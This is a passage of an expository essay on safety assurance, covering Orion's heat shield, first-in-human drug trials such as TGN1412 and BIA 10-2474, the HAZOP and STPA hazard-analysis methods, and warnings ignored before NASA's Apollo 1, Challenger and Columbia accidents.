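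Nobody caught a lunar disease, and NASA ended the quarantine after Apollo 14. This is not evidence that the quarantine worked, because if the Moon is lifeless, the result would have been the same without it. Inspectors could detect leaking cabinets without knowing anything about lunar microbes, but they could not have determined by inspection whether 21 days of isolation was long enough.

### Orion's heat shield

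NASA's independent safety panel warned in its 2014 annual report that the agency's new moon rocket and Orion capsule could be significantly more dangerous than calculated, especially on early flights. In late 2022, Orion flew around the Moon without a crew on Artemis I. Charred material broke away from its heat shield in more than 100 places, some over an inch deep.

Orion's heat shield used Avcoat, a material that protected the Apollo capsules by charring and wearing away. On Apollo, Avcoat filled more than 360,000 small cells in a honeycomb, while Orion's shield had 186 large blocks. *Normalization of deviance*, a critical article in The Space Review, notes that an earlier version of Orion's shield performed well on a test flight in 2014, after which NASA significantly changed the design. Little of Avcoat's long record therefore concerned the new form.

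A crew would probably have survived the Artemis I return, but the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) listed the heat shield among the problems that posed "significant risks to the safety of the crew".

NASA's engineers concluded that the blocks were not permeable enough, so gas that formed inside the hot material could not escape and cracked it. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that the more permeable parts of the Artemis I shield had not lost material in the same way, which is consistent with this explanation. The shield for the next mission, Artemis II, was already on its capsule. NASA kept it and planned a steeper return, which would shorten the time in the conditions that had caused the cracking.

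Critics, including former astronaut Charles Camarda, wanted an uncrewed flight to try the new route first. In *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, heat shield engineer Ed Pope told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed, but he put the shield's chance of failing between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5. He added that NASA already knew how to make a better shield.

Defenders could cite an explanation of the damage, extensive ground tests and an independent review. Paul Hill, a former NASA director of mission operations who led the review, told Stahl that he had expected to reject the plan but the engineers persuaded him. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the review team, considered the risk acceptable but still called the shield "deviant" in a CNN report that AccuWeather carried. Two worried former astronauts met the reviewers in January 2026 and, according to Stahl,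 appeared to accept the decision afterwards. Zimmerman reports in *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* that Camarda, whom NASA had invited to the meeting, continued to object.

NASA would not give a probability for the whole mission. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said the risk was probably worse than 1 in 50 but better than the 1 in 2 typical of a new rocket's first flight. Wall reports that Honeycutt also doubted the agency's models, which ranked micrometeoroids and orbital debris as the largest danger. He pointed out that the last two disasters had begun during launch.

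The inspector general reported a threshold of 1 in 30 for losing a crew on the first Artemis landing missions, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. With Benjamin and colleagues' typical margin, the risk NASA calculates from known hazards would have to be no more than 1 in 150 to meet that threshold.

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and returned its four astronauts safely on 10 April. Inspectors found nine spots of char loss on the heat shield, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). NASA reported soon after the flight that the shield's performance matched its ground tests, and in October NASA (2026) said further analysis confirmed that it had performed as expected.

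The safe return does little to settle the argument about risk, because even Pope estimated that the shield had an 80 to 98 percent chance of working. The nine spots are better evidence, because NASA's engineers had said that a steeper return would reduce the cracking, and the damage fell about as much as anyone could have hoped. That supports their explanation of the fault, though one flight cannot show how often the shield would fail.

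The steeper route also cut the distance Orion could travel after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 to 1,775 nautical miles, which leaves less room to avoid bad weather at the landing site. Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026) reports that NASA is switching to a more permeable Avcoat for Artemis III and later missions, partly to recover that range. The Artemis II shield provides only limited evidence about how the new material will behave on a longer return.

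## How is a new drug given to people for the first time?

Drug regulators have far more first attempts to learn from than NASA did. Penn Today reports that, excluding cancer drugs, more than 100,000 healthy people a year take part in phase 1 trials, the first stage of testing in humans. Researchers test each new compound in much the same way. They start with a dose that should be harmless, judging by animal studies, and raise it in steps.

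### From animals to the first volunteer

Researchers give the compound to animals at increasing doses and record the highest dose that does no visible harm, the "no observed adverse effect level" (NOAEL). They work out which dose would produce the same exposure in a person, then divide it by a safety factor, often ten, to get a starting dose. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) says the factor should reflect how novel the substance is, whether its effects last, and how well the animals represent people. The factor can protect people even when researchers don't know which organ the drug might damage. But a factor of ten fails if people are more than ten times as sensitive to the drug as the animals.

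Volunteers then take the drug in small groups, each at a higher dose than the last. Under the guideline, one volunteer in each group should take the drug before the others, often alongside someone who takes a placebo. Staff watch them and review their results before dosing the rest of the group. They then review the whole group's results before starting the next group.

The trial's written plan, or protocol, also sets stopping rules. In healthy volunteers, dosing must stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, such as one that threatens life or requires hospital care. It must also stop after severe but less dangerous reactions in two members of the same group. These rules apply whichever part of the body the drug affects, so staff can follow them without having predicted the harm. The guideline also calls for routine checks of the heart, blood and nervous system to catch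 effects unrelated to anything known about the drug.

Phase 2 trials test the drug in patients to see whether it works and at what dose. Phase 3 trials usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. After approval, doctors, patients and companies report suspected harms, and the regulator can add warnings or take the drug off the market.

### What inspectors check

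Inspectors check this work against three sets of rules. Good Manufacturing Practice concerns whether the vial contains what the label says, Good Laboratory Practice covers the animal safety studies, and Good Clinical Practice covers how a clinic runs a trial, including consent and medical records.

None of these inspections shows that the compound is safe. A clean laboratory inspection gives a reader reason to believe a report that no monkey fell ill, but not to believe that people will react as monkeys do. Weaver and colleagues called this backing evidence. The trial sequence produces evidence about the product itself, because every dose tests the compound in a human body. A 2006 trial in London showed the difference between these two kinds of evidence unusually clearly.

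### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that a German company, TeGenero, hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. T cells, which direct much of the immune response, normally need two signals before they act. TGN1412 could activate them through a single receptor, CD28. Parexel, a contract research company, ran the trial in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital.

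The dose was cautious by the usual method. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks, according to *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010). The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times less. A safety factor of ten would have allowed a dose 50 times as high, before any adjustment for differences between species.

The timing was much less cautious. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) lists when each of the eight men received his infusion on 13 March. The first got the drug at 8:00, the second got a placebo at 8:10, and the rest followed at ten-minute intervals. By 9:00 all six men in the drug group had received it.

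Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that five of the six developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. Their immune systems were releasing large amounts of cytokines, proteins that immune cells use to signal each other. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days.

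If staff had waited two hours after the first infusion, they would probably have seen that something was wrong and could have spared the other five men the drug. Attarwala writes that the first man already had symptoms when the last one was dosed. This is barely possible given the clinicians' times, because the earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion.

### What the regulators found

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, concluded that the cause was "an unexpected biological effect". BioWorld reported that the monkey studies complied with Good Laboratory Practice and that the batch met its specification. The trial also followed the protocol the MHRA had approved.

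The inspectors did find lapses in clinical practice. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Parexel back in hot water over drug trial errors* (2006) lists an incomplete medical history, missing contracts, a physician without adequate training and a failure to check TeGenero's insurance. Staff had also let the two men on placebo leave before confirming that they had received it. The MHRA judged that none of these lapses was likely to have contributed to the reactions. Its spokesperson told The Pharma Letter (*UK TGN1412 report blames unexpected biological effect*) that finding three or four such discrepancies in a trial was not uncommon. If harmless trials have as many lapses as this one, counting lapses beforehand would not have distinguished it from them.

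Parexel had no formal arrangement for 24-hour medical cover, which might have affected the men's treatment but did not cause their illness. A lawyer for two of the men complained that they had waited up to five hours for treatment. Suntharalingam and colleagues record that the men had received intravenous fluids by then, but that the first steroid came a median of 331 minutes after infusion, roughly four and a half hours after the headaches began. It is not clear that earlier steroids would have spared them intensive care.

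TGN1412 fits the category of underappreciated hazards better than that of unknown ones, much like the xenon at Hanford. An expert had written to the ethics committee on TeGenero's notepaper that the risk of a noticeable cytokine reaction was low, "although it cannot be completely excluded", and had promised close monitoring of cytokine levels. But under the protocol, blood samples went to an outside laboratory, and even the routine results from eight hours after infusion were not available as the emergency unfolded. The committee asked about the volunteers' pay and screening for tuberculosis and HIV, but, as the Royal Statistical Society points out, neither the committee nor the MHRA's medical assessor questioned the intervals between doses.

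### Why the monkeys stayed well

TeGenero's choice of monkeys was sensible because TGN1412 binds to their CD28 about as strongly as it does to the human version, but similar binding did not mean a similar effect. The most likely explanation is that experienced T cells called effector memory cells carry CD28 in people but not in the monkeys. The drug could therefore activate those cells in the volunteers but not in the monkeys. NIBSC, Britain's institute for biological standards, concluded that monkey studies would never have predicted the reaction. *Living in LALA land*, a 2024 review of antibody engineering, adds that activation also required the other end of the antibody to bind to receptors, and that people seem to have underestimated this part of the reaction.

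Some of the monkeys had moderate rises in cytokines without becoming ill, which was a faint warning. A test on human blood might have given a clearer one. Geoff Hale, an Oxford immunologist, told Pincock, in *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*, that laboratories already tested similar drugs by adding them to blood and measuring the cytokines, but that regulators did not require it. The details of the test would have mattered for TGN1412, because Stebbings and colleagues (2007), in *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, got a striking release of cytokines from human white blood cells when they fixed the antibody in place rather than leaving it free in solution. They also found that the volunteers' dose was close to the one that stimulates the immune system most.

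### Starting from the smallest effect

The NOAEL is the dose at which harm has not yet appeared in animals. After the London trial, European regulators promoted a different starting point for high-risk drugs, the "minimal anticipated biological effect level" (MABEL). This is the lowest dose that researchers expect to have any effect in a person. They estimate it partly from tests on human cells and from the share of the drug's target receptors that a dose would occupy.

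In the simplest model of binding, that share is

occupancy = C / (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half the receptors. A concentration of nine times K occupies 90% of them, while one-ninth of K occupies 10%. To get from 90% to 10%, researchers would have to cut the dose by a factor of 81, even if no animal had fallen ill at the higher dose.

The method is safer for a drug like TGN1412, but researchers must still know which effect to look for. If they had used a cell test that missed TGN1412's cytokine release, they would have calculated a MABEL that was too high. The method also protects less well against harm a drug causes by acting on something other than its target. The European Medicines Agency therefore does not require it for every drug. Researchers may base the first dose on the MABEL, the NOAEL or the dose expected to have a useful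 effect, depending on how uncertain they are.

The British government's expert group, led by Gordon Duff, also recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and then waiting, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported. This precaution depends much less on understanding the drug. The *Randomised controlled phase I trial of a SARS‐CoV‐2 monoclonal antibody* used groups of eight, with six people on the drug and two on placebo, as in London. But in each group, two people received their doses first, one the drug and one placebo, while the other six waited.

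### BIA 10-2474

Ten years after TGN1412, a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 went wrong in Rennes, France. The drug, from the Portuguese company Bial, blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like molecules. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, report that before that, volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and others had taken it in a study of the effect of food, without a serious reaction.

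The next part of the trial tested repeated doses. In January 2016, six people who had taken 50 milligrams a day for five or six days suffered serious reactions, and one of them died. Each daily dose was half the largest single dose, but five doses total 250 milligrams. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes a possible threshold effect that no one had expected from the earlier data. One volunteer went to hospital on the evening of 10 January, and the other five took another dose the next morning.

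Experience with other drugs that had the same target was a misleading guide to the safety of BIA 10-2474. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without such injuries. American and European regulators eventually concluded that the harm came from something specific to BIA 10-2474 and not from blocking FAAH, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*.

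Reviewers still disagree about how much warning the animals gave. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of dose prediction, says the animals tolerated the drug adequately. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, also from 2026, reports that several animals died while researchers were looking for the highest tolerable dose, and that animals became unsteady and weak even at doses below the toxic range. High doses of many drugs kill animals, so the deaths alone prove little. The unsteadiness looks more significant now that people know the drug injured the brain.

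Investigators found shortcomings in how the trial was run but concluded that it had complied with the existing rules (Research Professional News, *Guidance for early clinical trials changed following death*, 2017). The European Medicines Agency then revised its guideline, and the new version took effect in February 2018. Companies must now describe what they do not know about a drug and how they will handle that uncertainty. They must set a maximum exposure in advance and judge it by the most exposed individual rather than the group's average. They must also tell investigators and participants about a serious reaction before the next planned dose.

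The guideline also says that single doses should already have covered the exposure expected from repeated doses. This check compares the peak level and the exposure over one dosing interval, so a drug could pass it and still do harm that builds up over several days. The European Medicines Agency's web page for the guideline, *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials*, still presents the 2017 revision.

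### How often do early trials go wrong?

Disasters like these are rare. Penn Today describes an analysis of 394 phase 1 trials that Pfizer ran between 2004 and 2011, with 11,028 participants. There were 34 serious events and no deaths. Eleven of the events were related to the drug, or about one per 1,000 participants.

By the rule of three, no deaths among 11,028 people suggests a death rate below about 1 in 3,700. That is too optimistic for a new compound, because people in the same trial take the same drug, which may injure all of them, as in London. If we count trials instead of people, the 394 trials without a death suggest only that fewer than about 1 in 130 trials would involve a death. Even that figure comes from one experienced company, and not all of its trials were first-in-human.

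*Risks of phase I research with healthy participants* is larger, with 475 trials and 27,185 participants, and reports a median of zero serious events. This means that at least half the trials had none, so a few disastrous trials would not change the median.

There was much less evidence about drugs like TGN1412. Early reassurances after the London trial relied mainly on experience with ordinary chemical compounds. The MHRA looked back and found that it had approved 40 first-in-human antibody trials since May 2004. Even if all 40 had gone well, the true rate of disasters could have been around 7%.

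Problems after approval are far more common. Downing and colleagues (JAMA, 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a safety communication. Companies withdrew only three, so most of these drugs were still worth using with better warnings. The median time from approval to the first such problem was 4.2 years.

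### What a trial of a given size can miss

If each person who takes the drug counts as one test, the formula for a clean run of tests also gives the chance that a trial has no cases of a given harm. The second column of the table gives the highest rate of harm that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a trial that has no cases.

| People on the drug | Highest rate still possible | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 harm |
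| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 39% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 74% |

A trial of six people can detect a harm that affects nearly everyone who takes the drug, as with TGN1412, but it will miss most others. Even a trial of 3,000 people will usually miss a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, which would injure about 100 people if a million took the drug. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, was on the market until reports of liver failure led to its withdrawal. *Beyond Body Weight* notes that standard laboratory tests had not reliably detected the chemistry responsible.

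The table also relies on someone recognising the first case as an effect of the drug. That is reasonable to expect for sudden organ failure in a healthy young man, but not for a heart attack in an elderly patient. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients would have a heart attack during a trial without the drug, and the drug raises that to 12. With 1,500 patients in each group, researchers would expect 15 heart attacks without the drug and 18 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

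### Conditions for staged exposure

Raising the dose in steps works best when few people take each new dose, when staff can measure the dose on a scale that tracks the danger, and when harm appears before the next step. In the London trial, staff could measure the dose, but they gave it to six people within an hour without waiting to see how the first would react. In the Rennes trial, staff measured the dose in milligrams per day, which turned out not to track the danger.

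Harm that takes months to appear is harder to deal with, because a longer pause between volunteers may not be practical. Attarwala describes fialuridine, an antiviral drug for hepatitis B. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the human dose, and 43 patients had taken it for two or four weeks with no sign of liver damage on first examination. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. Researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but by then it had built up in patients' tissues. Five people died, and two survived only because of liver transplants. When researchers later gave fialuridine to woodchucks infected with a similar virus, the animals did not begin to lose weight until the 12th week. A four-week study could not have detected such delayed harm, however many patients had taken part.

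Thalidomide's danger was even harder to detect, because most of the people who took the drug were unharmed. The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold it as a sedative from 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe limb defects and other injuries in about 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961. The danger was greatest between about three and five weeks after conception, when a single tablet could be enough to cause harm. Testing ever higher doses in men, or in women who were not pregnant, would not have revealed this danger.

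Most of the injuries became visible only at birth, about eight months after the mother had taken the drug. If the number of users doubled every two months, 16 times as many people would be taking it by the time the first affected baby was born. Regulators now require animal studies of reproduction, and some companies keep registries of women who take a drug while pregnant. A registry can shorten the time it takes to connect a drug with an injury, but most injuries of this kind would still not be visible until birth.

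## Can a procedure find hazards that are on no list?

Some safety procedures are meant to help engineers discover hazards in a design that nobody has operated yet. Critics of process assurance object that most procedures guard only against past accidents, like the drug-testing rules that regulators tightened after thalidomide.

Two of these are HAZOP (hazard and operability study) and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Engineers in Britain developed HAZOP for chemical plants. Leveson developed STPA at MIT, largely because she thought older methods were poorly suited to software. A small chemical reactor from *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, by her colleague Thomas, can illustrate both methods. A toxic catalyst flows into the reactor, the reaction produces heat and pressure, and water and a condenser provide cooling. Suppose a computer controls one valve for the catalyst and another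 for the water.

### HAZOP

A HAZOP team writes down what each part of the design should do, one part at a time. For the water pipe, this "design intent" might be that 100 litres a minute flow to the condenser whenever there is catalyst in the reactor. The team then combines the intent with a standard set of guide words, such as "no", "less" and "reverse". Each combination describes a deviation, and the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next and whether the design already deals with it.

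| Guide word | Possible cause | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No water | Someone has shut the water main for repairs | The reactor overheats, bursts and releases toxic chemicals |
| Less water | Mineral deposits have narrowed the pipe | The reactor overheats slowly |
| More water | The valve opens too far | The reaction stalls, and chemicals build up and later react all at once |
| Reverse flow | The condenser leaks, and pressure in the main drops | Toxic chemicals flow back into the water supply |
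| Other than water | Air got into the pipe during maintenance | The condenser cools poorly although the valve is open |

A team could find the reverse-flow hazard without having heard of any accident like it. But guide words only prompt questions, and the team still has to know enough to answer them. A HAZOP of the Boeing 777's fuel system might have led someone to ask about ice in the pipes. To find the hazard behind the 2008 accident at Heathrow, that person would also have had to realise that ice could build up and break loose all at once.

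Another weakness is that the team looks for deviations from the design intent, so it may miss hazards in the intended behaviour itself.

### STPA

In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the system states, or hazards, that could lead to them (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*). For the reactor, Thomas lists economic loss and deaths from toxic exposure as the losses. The matching hazards are an inability to make the product and a release of toxic chemicals.

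Next, the analysts draw a diagram of what controls what. Here an operator commands the computer, the computer commands the valves, and sensors send information back. Third, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives four ways, which the table applies to the computer's command to open the catalyst valve.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
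| --- | --- |
| The computer does not give it when it should | The plant makes no product |
| The computer gives it when it should not | Catalyst enters while no water is flowing |
| The computer gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Catalyst enters before the water has reached full flow |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | More catalyst enters than the condenser can cope with |

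In the last step, the analysts work out why each of these might happen. Suppose a switch on the water valve signals that the valve is open, and the software treats this as proof that water is flowing. If someone has shut the water main, the computer will let catalyst into an uncooled reactor, even though the valve, the switch and the software all worked as designed. The analysts could then require the catalyst valve to stay closed until a flow meter detects enough water.

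A HAZOP team could also find the closed main by using the guide word "no". The advantage of STPA is that analysts have to consider what the software would do next.

Leveson and Thomas give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as a real example. Its legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded, and the software responded by shutting down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew about the false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. STPA is meant to find this kind of hazard, though explaining an accident this way afterwards is much easier than predicting it.

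### Comparing the methods

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. They add that in some cases an accident had happened that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. Their handbook gives no counts to support these strong claims, and they developed and teach the method themselves.

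The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, ran one of the best-known comparisons. Its team applied six methods to two incidents at nuclear plants and described the work to the NRC's advisers in a meeting that the NRC transcribed. Thomas was on the team, and Bruce Geddes, who presented much of the work, said Thomas "taught us a lot" about STPA.

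The first incident involved a pump that injects water into a reactor in an emergency. A steam turbine drives the pump, and the plant had recently installed a digital controller for it. When the reactor's water level falls, a steam valve opens, and a switch on that valve signals the controller to start. The controller then adjusts a second valve to regulate the flow. No component failed in the incident. The STPA results in Thomas's *Digital I&C* (2018) include a command to open the second valve further when the turbine is already turning too fast. One possible cause was a start signal that came too late because the switch was out of position or had the wrong setting.

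Thomas calls this a "blind test" in which STPA identified the problem. Geddes told the advisers that the team had picked incidents it had already researched. Both statements can be true if the people who applied STPA had not seen that research. Even so, one success is very little evidence, because a method that works only 5% of the time could also succeed in a single trial.

In the second incident, technicians replacing a failed communications module dropped a screw, which short-circuited the backplane, the board the modules plug into. A second module stopped working, and half the control system lost contact with the other half. Valves closed automatically when they received no signal, which left too few pumps to cool the condenser, and the plant shut down.

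The EPRI team had already analyzed this system with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each component can fail. The engineers had about 30 years of experience, yet they had not listed a failed backplane. "We could have, we should have and we would have, but we didn't," Geddes said. They found it with HAZOP, by asking what could cause a communications module to have no signal. But this test was not blind. Geddes said they had turned to HAZOP to see if it would find the incident the plant had reported. They also needed a trained facilitator from Rolls-Royce to take them through the method at least twice.

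The advisers found further gaps. A table of valve failures left out the possibility of a closed valve opening by itself, although a team member believed the underlying analysis had included it. John Stetkar also pointed out that the FMEA assumed the backup controller would always work. He blamed this gap on the person applying FMEA rather than on the method. If he was right, an auditor who knows only which method a developer used knows fairly little about how good the search was.

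In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) applied STPA to a backup cooling system for spent fuel at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. This study was more independent, since Koivisto works for the consultancy Jensen Hughes and did not help develop the method. The plant's existing risk model covered 40 ways that 27 components could fail, plus four operator errors. The STPA analysis matched all 44 and described the operator errors in more detail. Koivisto nevertheless concluded that STPA seemed to offer little benefit for the extra time it took.

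That conclusion may not apply to more complex systems. People operated most of the Loviisa system by hand, and it had no automated control, so STPA had little software to examine. The study also mainly tested whether STPA could recover hazards already on a list, which is easier than finding new ones.

Koivisto also noticed that the number of scenarios depends heavily on how readily the analyst combines similar causes, so it is hard to interpret a claim that one method found "many more" scenarios than another. Neither the EPRI trial nor the Loviisa study had enough teams to separate the quality of a method from the skill of the people using it. A better trial would randomly assign methods to many separate teams and give them all the same unfamiliar designs, each with flaws known only to the organisers. In *Reducing Our Ignorance*, Holloway and Johnson call for realistic experiments on new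 methods before they come into wide use.

### Estimating what a search has missed

Developers can also look for hazards by running the system, and the results can give a rough idea of how much they have missed. Suppose engineers put a new system through 400 test episodes and sort the problems they see into types. Some types appear many times, but 12 appear only once. The chance that the next episode will show a new type is then approximately

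number of types seen once / number of episodes = 12 / 400 = 3%

Alan Turing devised this estimate during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate rests on setting aside one of the 400 episodes and checking whether it showed a type of problem that the other 399 did not. This is true only of the 12 episodes whose type appeared once. The reasoning assumes, for simplicity, that each episode shows at most one type of problem. With only 12 types that appeared once, the estimate is imprecise, and the true chance could easily be closer to 1% or 5%.

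A 3% chance is large for a system that many people will use. If future use resembles the tests, about 30,000 in a million uses would involve a type of problem that never appeared in testing. The figure could be much higher if customers use the system in ways the testers never tried.

The estimate also does not measure severity. The unseen problems might all be trivial, or one might be catastrophic. Even an estimate of zero would not rule out a rare disaster, for the same reason that a small drug trial can miss a rare harm.

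The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the problems, just as counts of STPA scenarios do. If they merged the 12 rare types into broader categories that had already appeared several times, the estimate would fall to zero even though no one had learned anything new. They should therefore decide how to sort problems before they see the results.

Analysts in a HAZOP or STPA search do not pick hazards at random, so the Good-Turing estimate does not suit these searches. A developer can instead estimate how many hazards were missed by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 25, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, there are about 50 in total. The teams have found 35, so about 15 remain. The real number is probably higher, because both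 teams tend to notice the obvious hazards and overlook the obscure ones. Teams with the same training may also miss the same hazards.

### Losses, boundaries and completeness

Analysts can search only for causes of the losses they have named. In the Loviisa study, the only named loss was the melting of spent fuel. That was reasonable for the study's purpose, but it meant Koivisto was not looking for ways the system might injure a worker. People may not yet know all the kinds of harm a first-of-a-kind system can do.

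Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the designers have some control over. They describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. STPA would have led analysts to ask when disabling a car might be harmful, but someone would still have had to think of ferries.

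No method can prove that its users have found every hazard. Thomas labels his diagram of possible causes "not intended to be complete". When one of the NRC's advisers asked whether HAZOP's guide words were adequate for digital controls, Geddes replied that it was hard to tell without much more research. Leveson (2020) writes in *Safety III* that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed people could foresee and prevent everything.

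Defenders of process assurance can accept all this and still argue that a real search is better evidence than a fixed checklist. The earlier example of an auditor who was 60% sure that a hazard list was complete shows why. Suppose a new search would have a 50% chance of finding something if the list were incomplete. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the list is complete rises to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75

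If the auditor only confirms that the developer has dealt with every item on the list, the probability stays at 0.6. A search that does find hazards is also useful, because engineers can fix them and because it shows that the team can find hazards that were not on the list.

This argument is sound, but it depends on the 50%. If the search had a 5% chance of finding a missing hazard, a clean result would raise the probability to just 0.61. Better trials could measure this chance for familiar kinds of system, but for a new kind it would remain partly a guess, which is one reason to add a margin for unknown risk.

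A falling rate of discovery is further evidence. If testers found 20 new types of problem in their first 100 episodes and three in their last 100, they have probably found most of the common ones. But the rate also falls when people get tired or keep running similar tests. The best way to tell why it fell is to bring in a new team or try another method. EPRI's engineers finished their FMEA without listing the backplane and found it only after switching to HAZOP.

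Checklists are still useful in the search. Myron Hecht, a consultant to the NRC's advisers, asked whether analysts need to know how things fail and would benefit from having a list in mind. Geddes agreed but said checklists were not enough.

### Signs of a real search

An auditor who wants to know whether a developer has really searched for hazards, or has only filled in the forms, could ask for:

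- The losses and system boundary that the analysts chose, with their reasons for leaving anything out.
- Dated versions of the hazard list. If the list has not changed since the first week, the team probably was not looking very hard.
- Design changes that resulted from the search, especially expensive ones. A developer has little reason to make these for show.
- The original worksheets, including the hazards that analysts dismissed and why. One of the NRC's advisers noted that such a record lets engineers reconsider a hazard when the design changes.
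- The names and training of the people who took part. Thomas says that learning to apply STPA properly takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction.
- The number of new hazards found over time, along with the effort spent and the rules for deciding what counts as new.
- The results of a second search by people who had not seen the first, and how far the two lists overlap.
- The results of a test in which someone hid known flaws in a copy of the design. The share that the team found gives a rough estimate of how good its search is, though real hazards may be harder to find than planted ones.
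- A list of surprises from later tests, showing which of them the analysts had predicted.

Regulators already do some of this work. NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* is for staff who evaluate a company's hazard analysis. Auditors can also do a small search for hazards themselves. In an NRC case study, staff applied STPA to a design as outside reviewers. They assumed that operators would have to pause for certain checks before raising the reactor's power, but they could not find the checks, or the reasons for them, in the documents.

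## What can an auditor detect without knowing the hazard?

An auditor can find out what an organisation does when its own people report a danger, even without being able to tell whether its search for hazards was good enough. This is probably the best practical argument for process audits, because someone inside the organisation had noticed the problem before several disasters. That was true, to different degrees, of Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia, the three accidents in which NASA lost the crew of a spacecraft.

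### Three accidents with warnings

On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a ground test. The cabin contained pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch. In 1966, a test rig for the capsule's life-support equipment had caught fire in pure oxygen at only 5 pounds per square inch, but people without security clearance could not read the report on that fire (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020, *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations*). Thirteen months before the Apollo 1 fire, the president of North American Aviation, which built the capsule, also heard a critical assessment of how his company organised its work. The company later shipped the capsule with too much work unfinished.

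At least two procedures failed. The incident report did not reach everyone who needed it, and the plan for the ground test included no preparations for rescuing the crew from a fire. The test did not require the crew to lock all the hatches, but they had asked to practise an emergency escape at the end because launch was three weeks away and they had never rehearsed one.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had repeatedly seen the joint behave unexpectedly and received internal warnings about its seal, but they came to accept the problem without testing the joint adequately. The night before the launch, Thiokol engineers advised against flying in the cold. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why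 The Accident Occurred* (2003) quotes the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, as finding that NASA had required a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. The launch review failed because the managers who made the final decision did not know all the facts. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known them.

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, also killing seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. According to NASA's list of the investigators' findings, foam was known to have come off the same part of the tank seven times in 72 missions with usable images. The Shuttle had survived the first six, which reassured managers more than it should have. As with a drug trial of six people, six good outcomes are consistent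 with up to a 39% chance of disaster each time.

The last of those six had happened a few months earlier. At the review before the next flight, managers accepted the foam loss by restating old assessments, and the manager who later chaired Columbia's mission management team called that reasoning "lousy" in an email. Nobody raised the foam at Columbia's review. During the flight, NASA engineers and managers asked three times for images of the wing, according to Spaceflight Now. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers refused the images and still expected engineers to prove that the crew was in danger. The foam was about 400 times larger than the debris that the engineers' damage model was designed for. The engineers had 40 minutes to brief one group, but the mission's managers spent three minutes on the subject.

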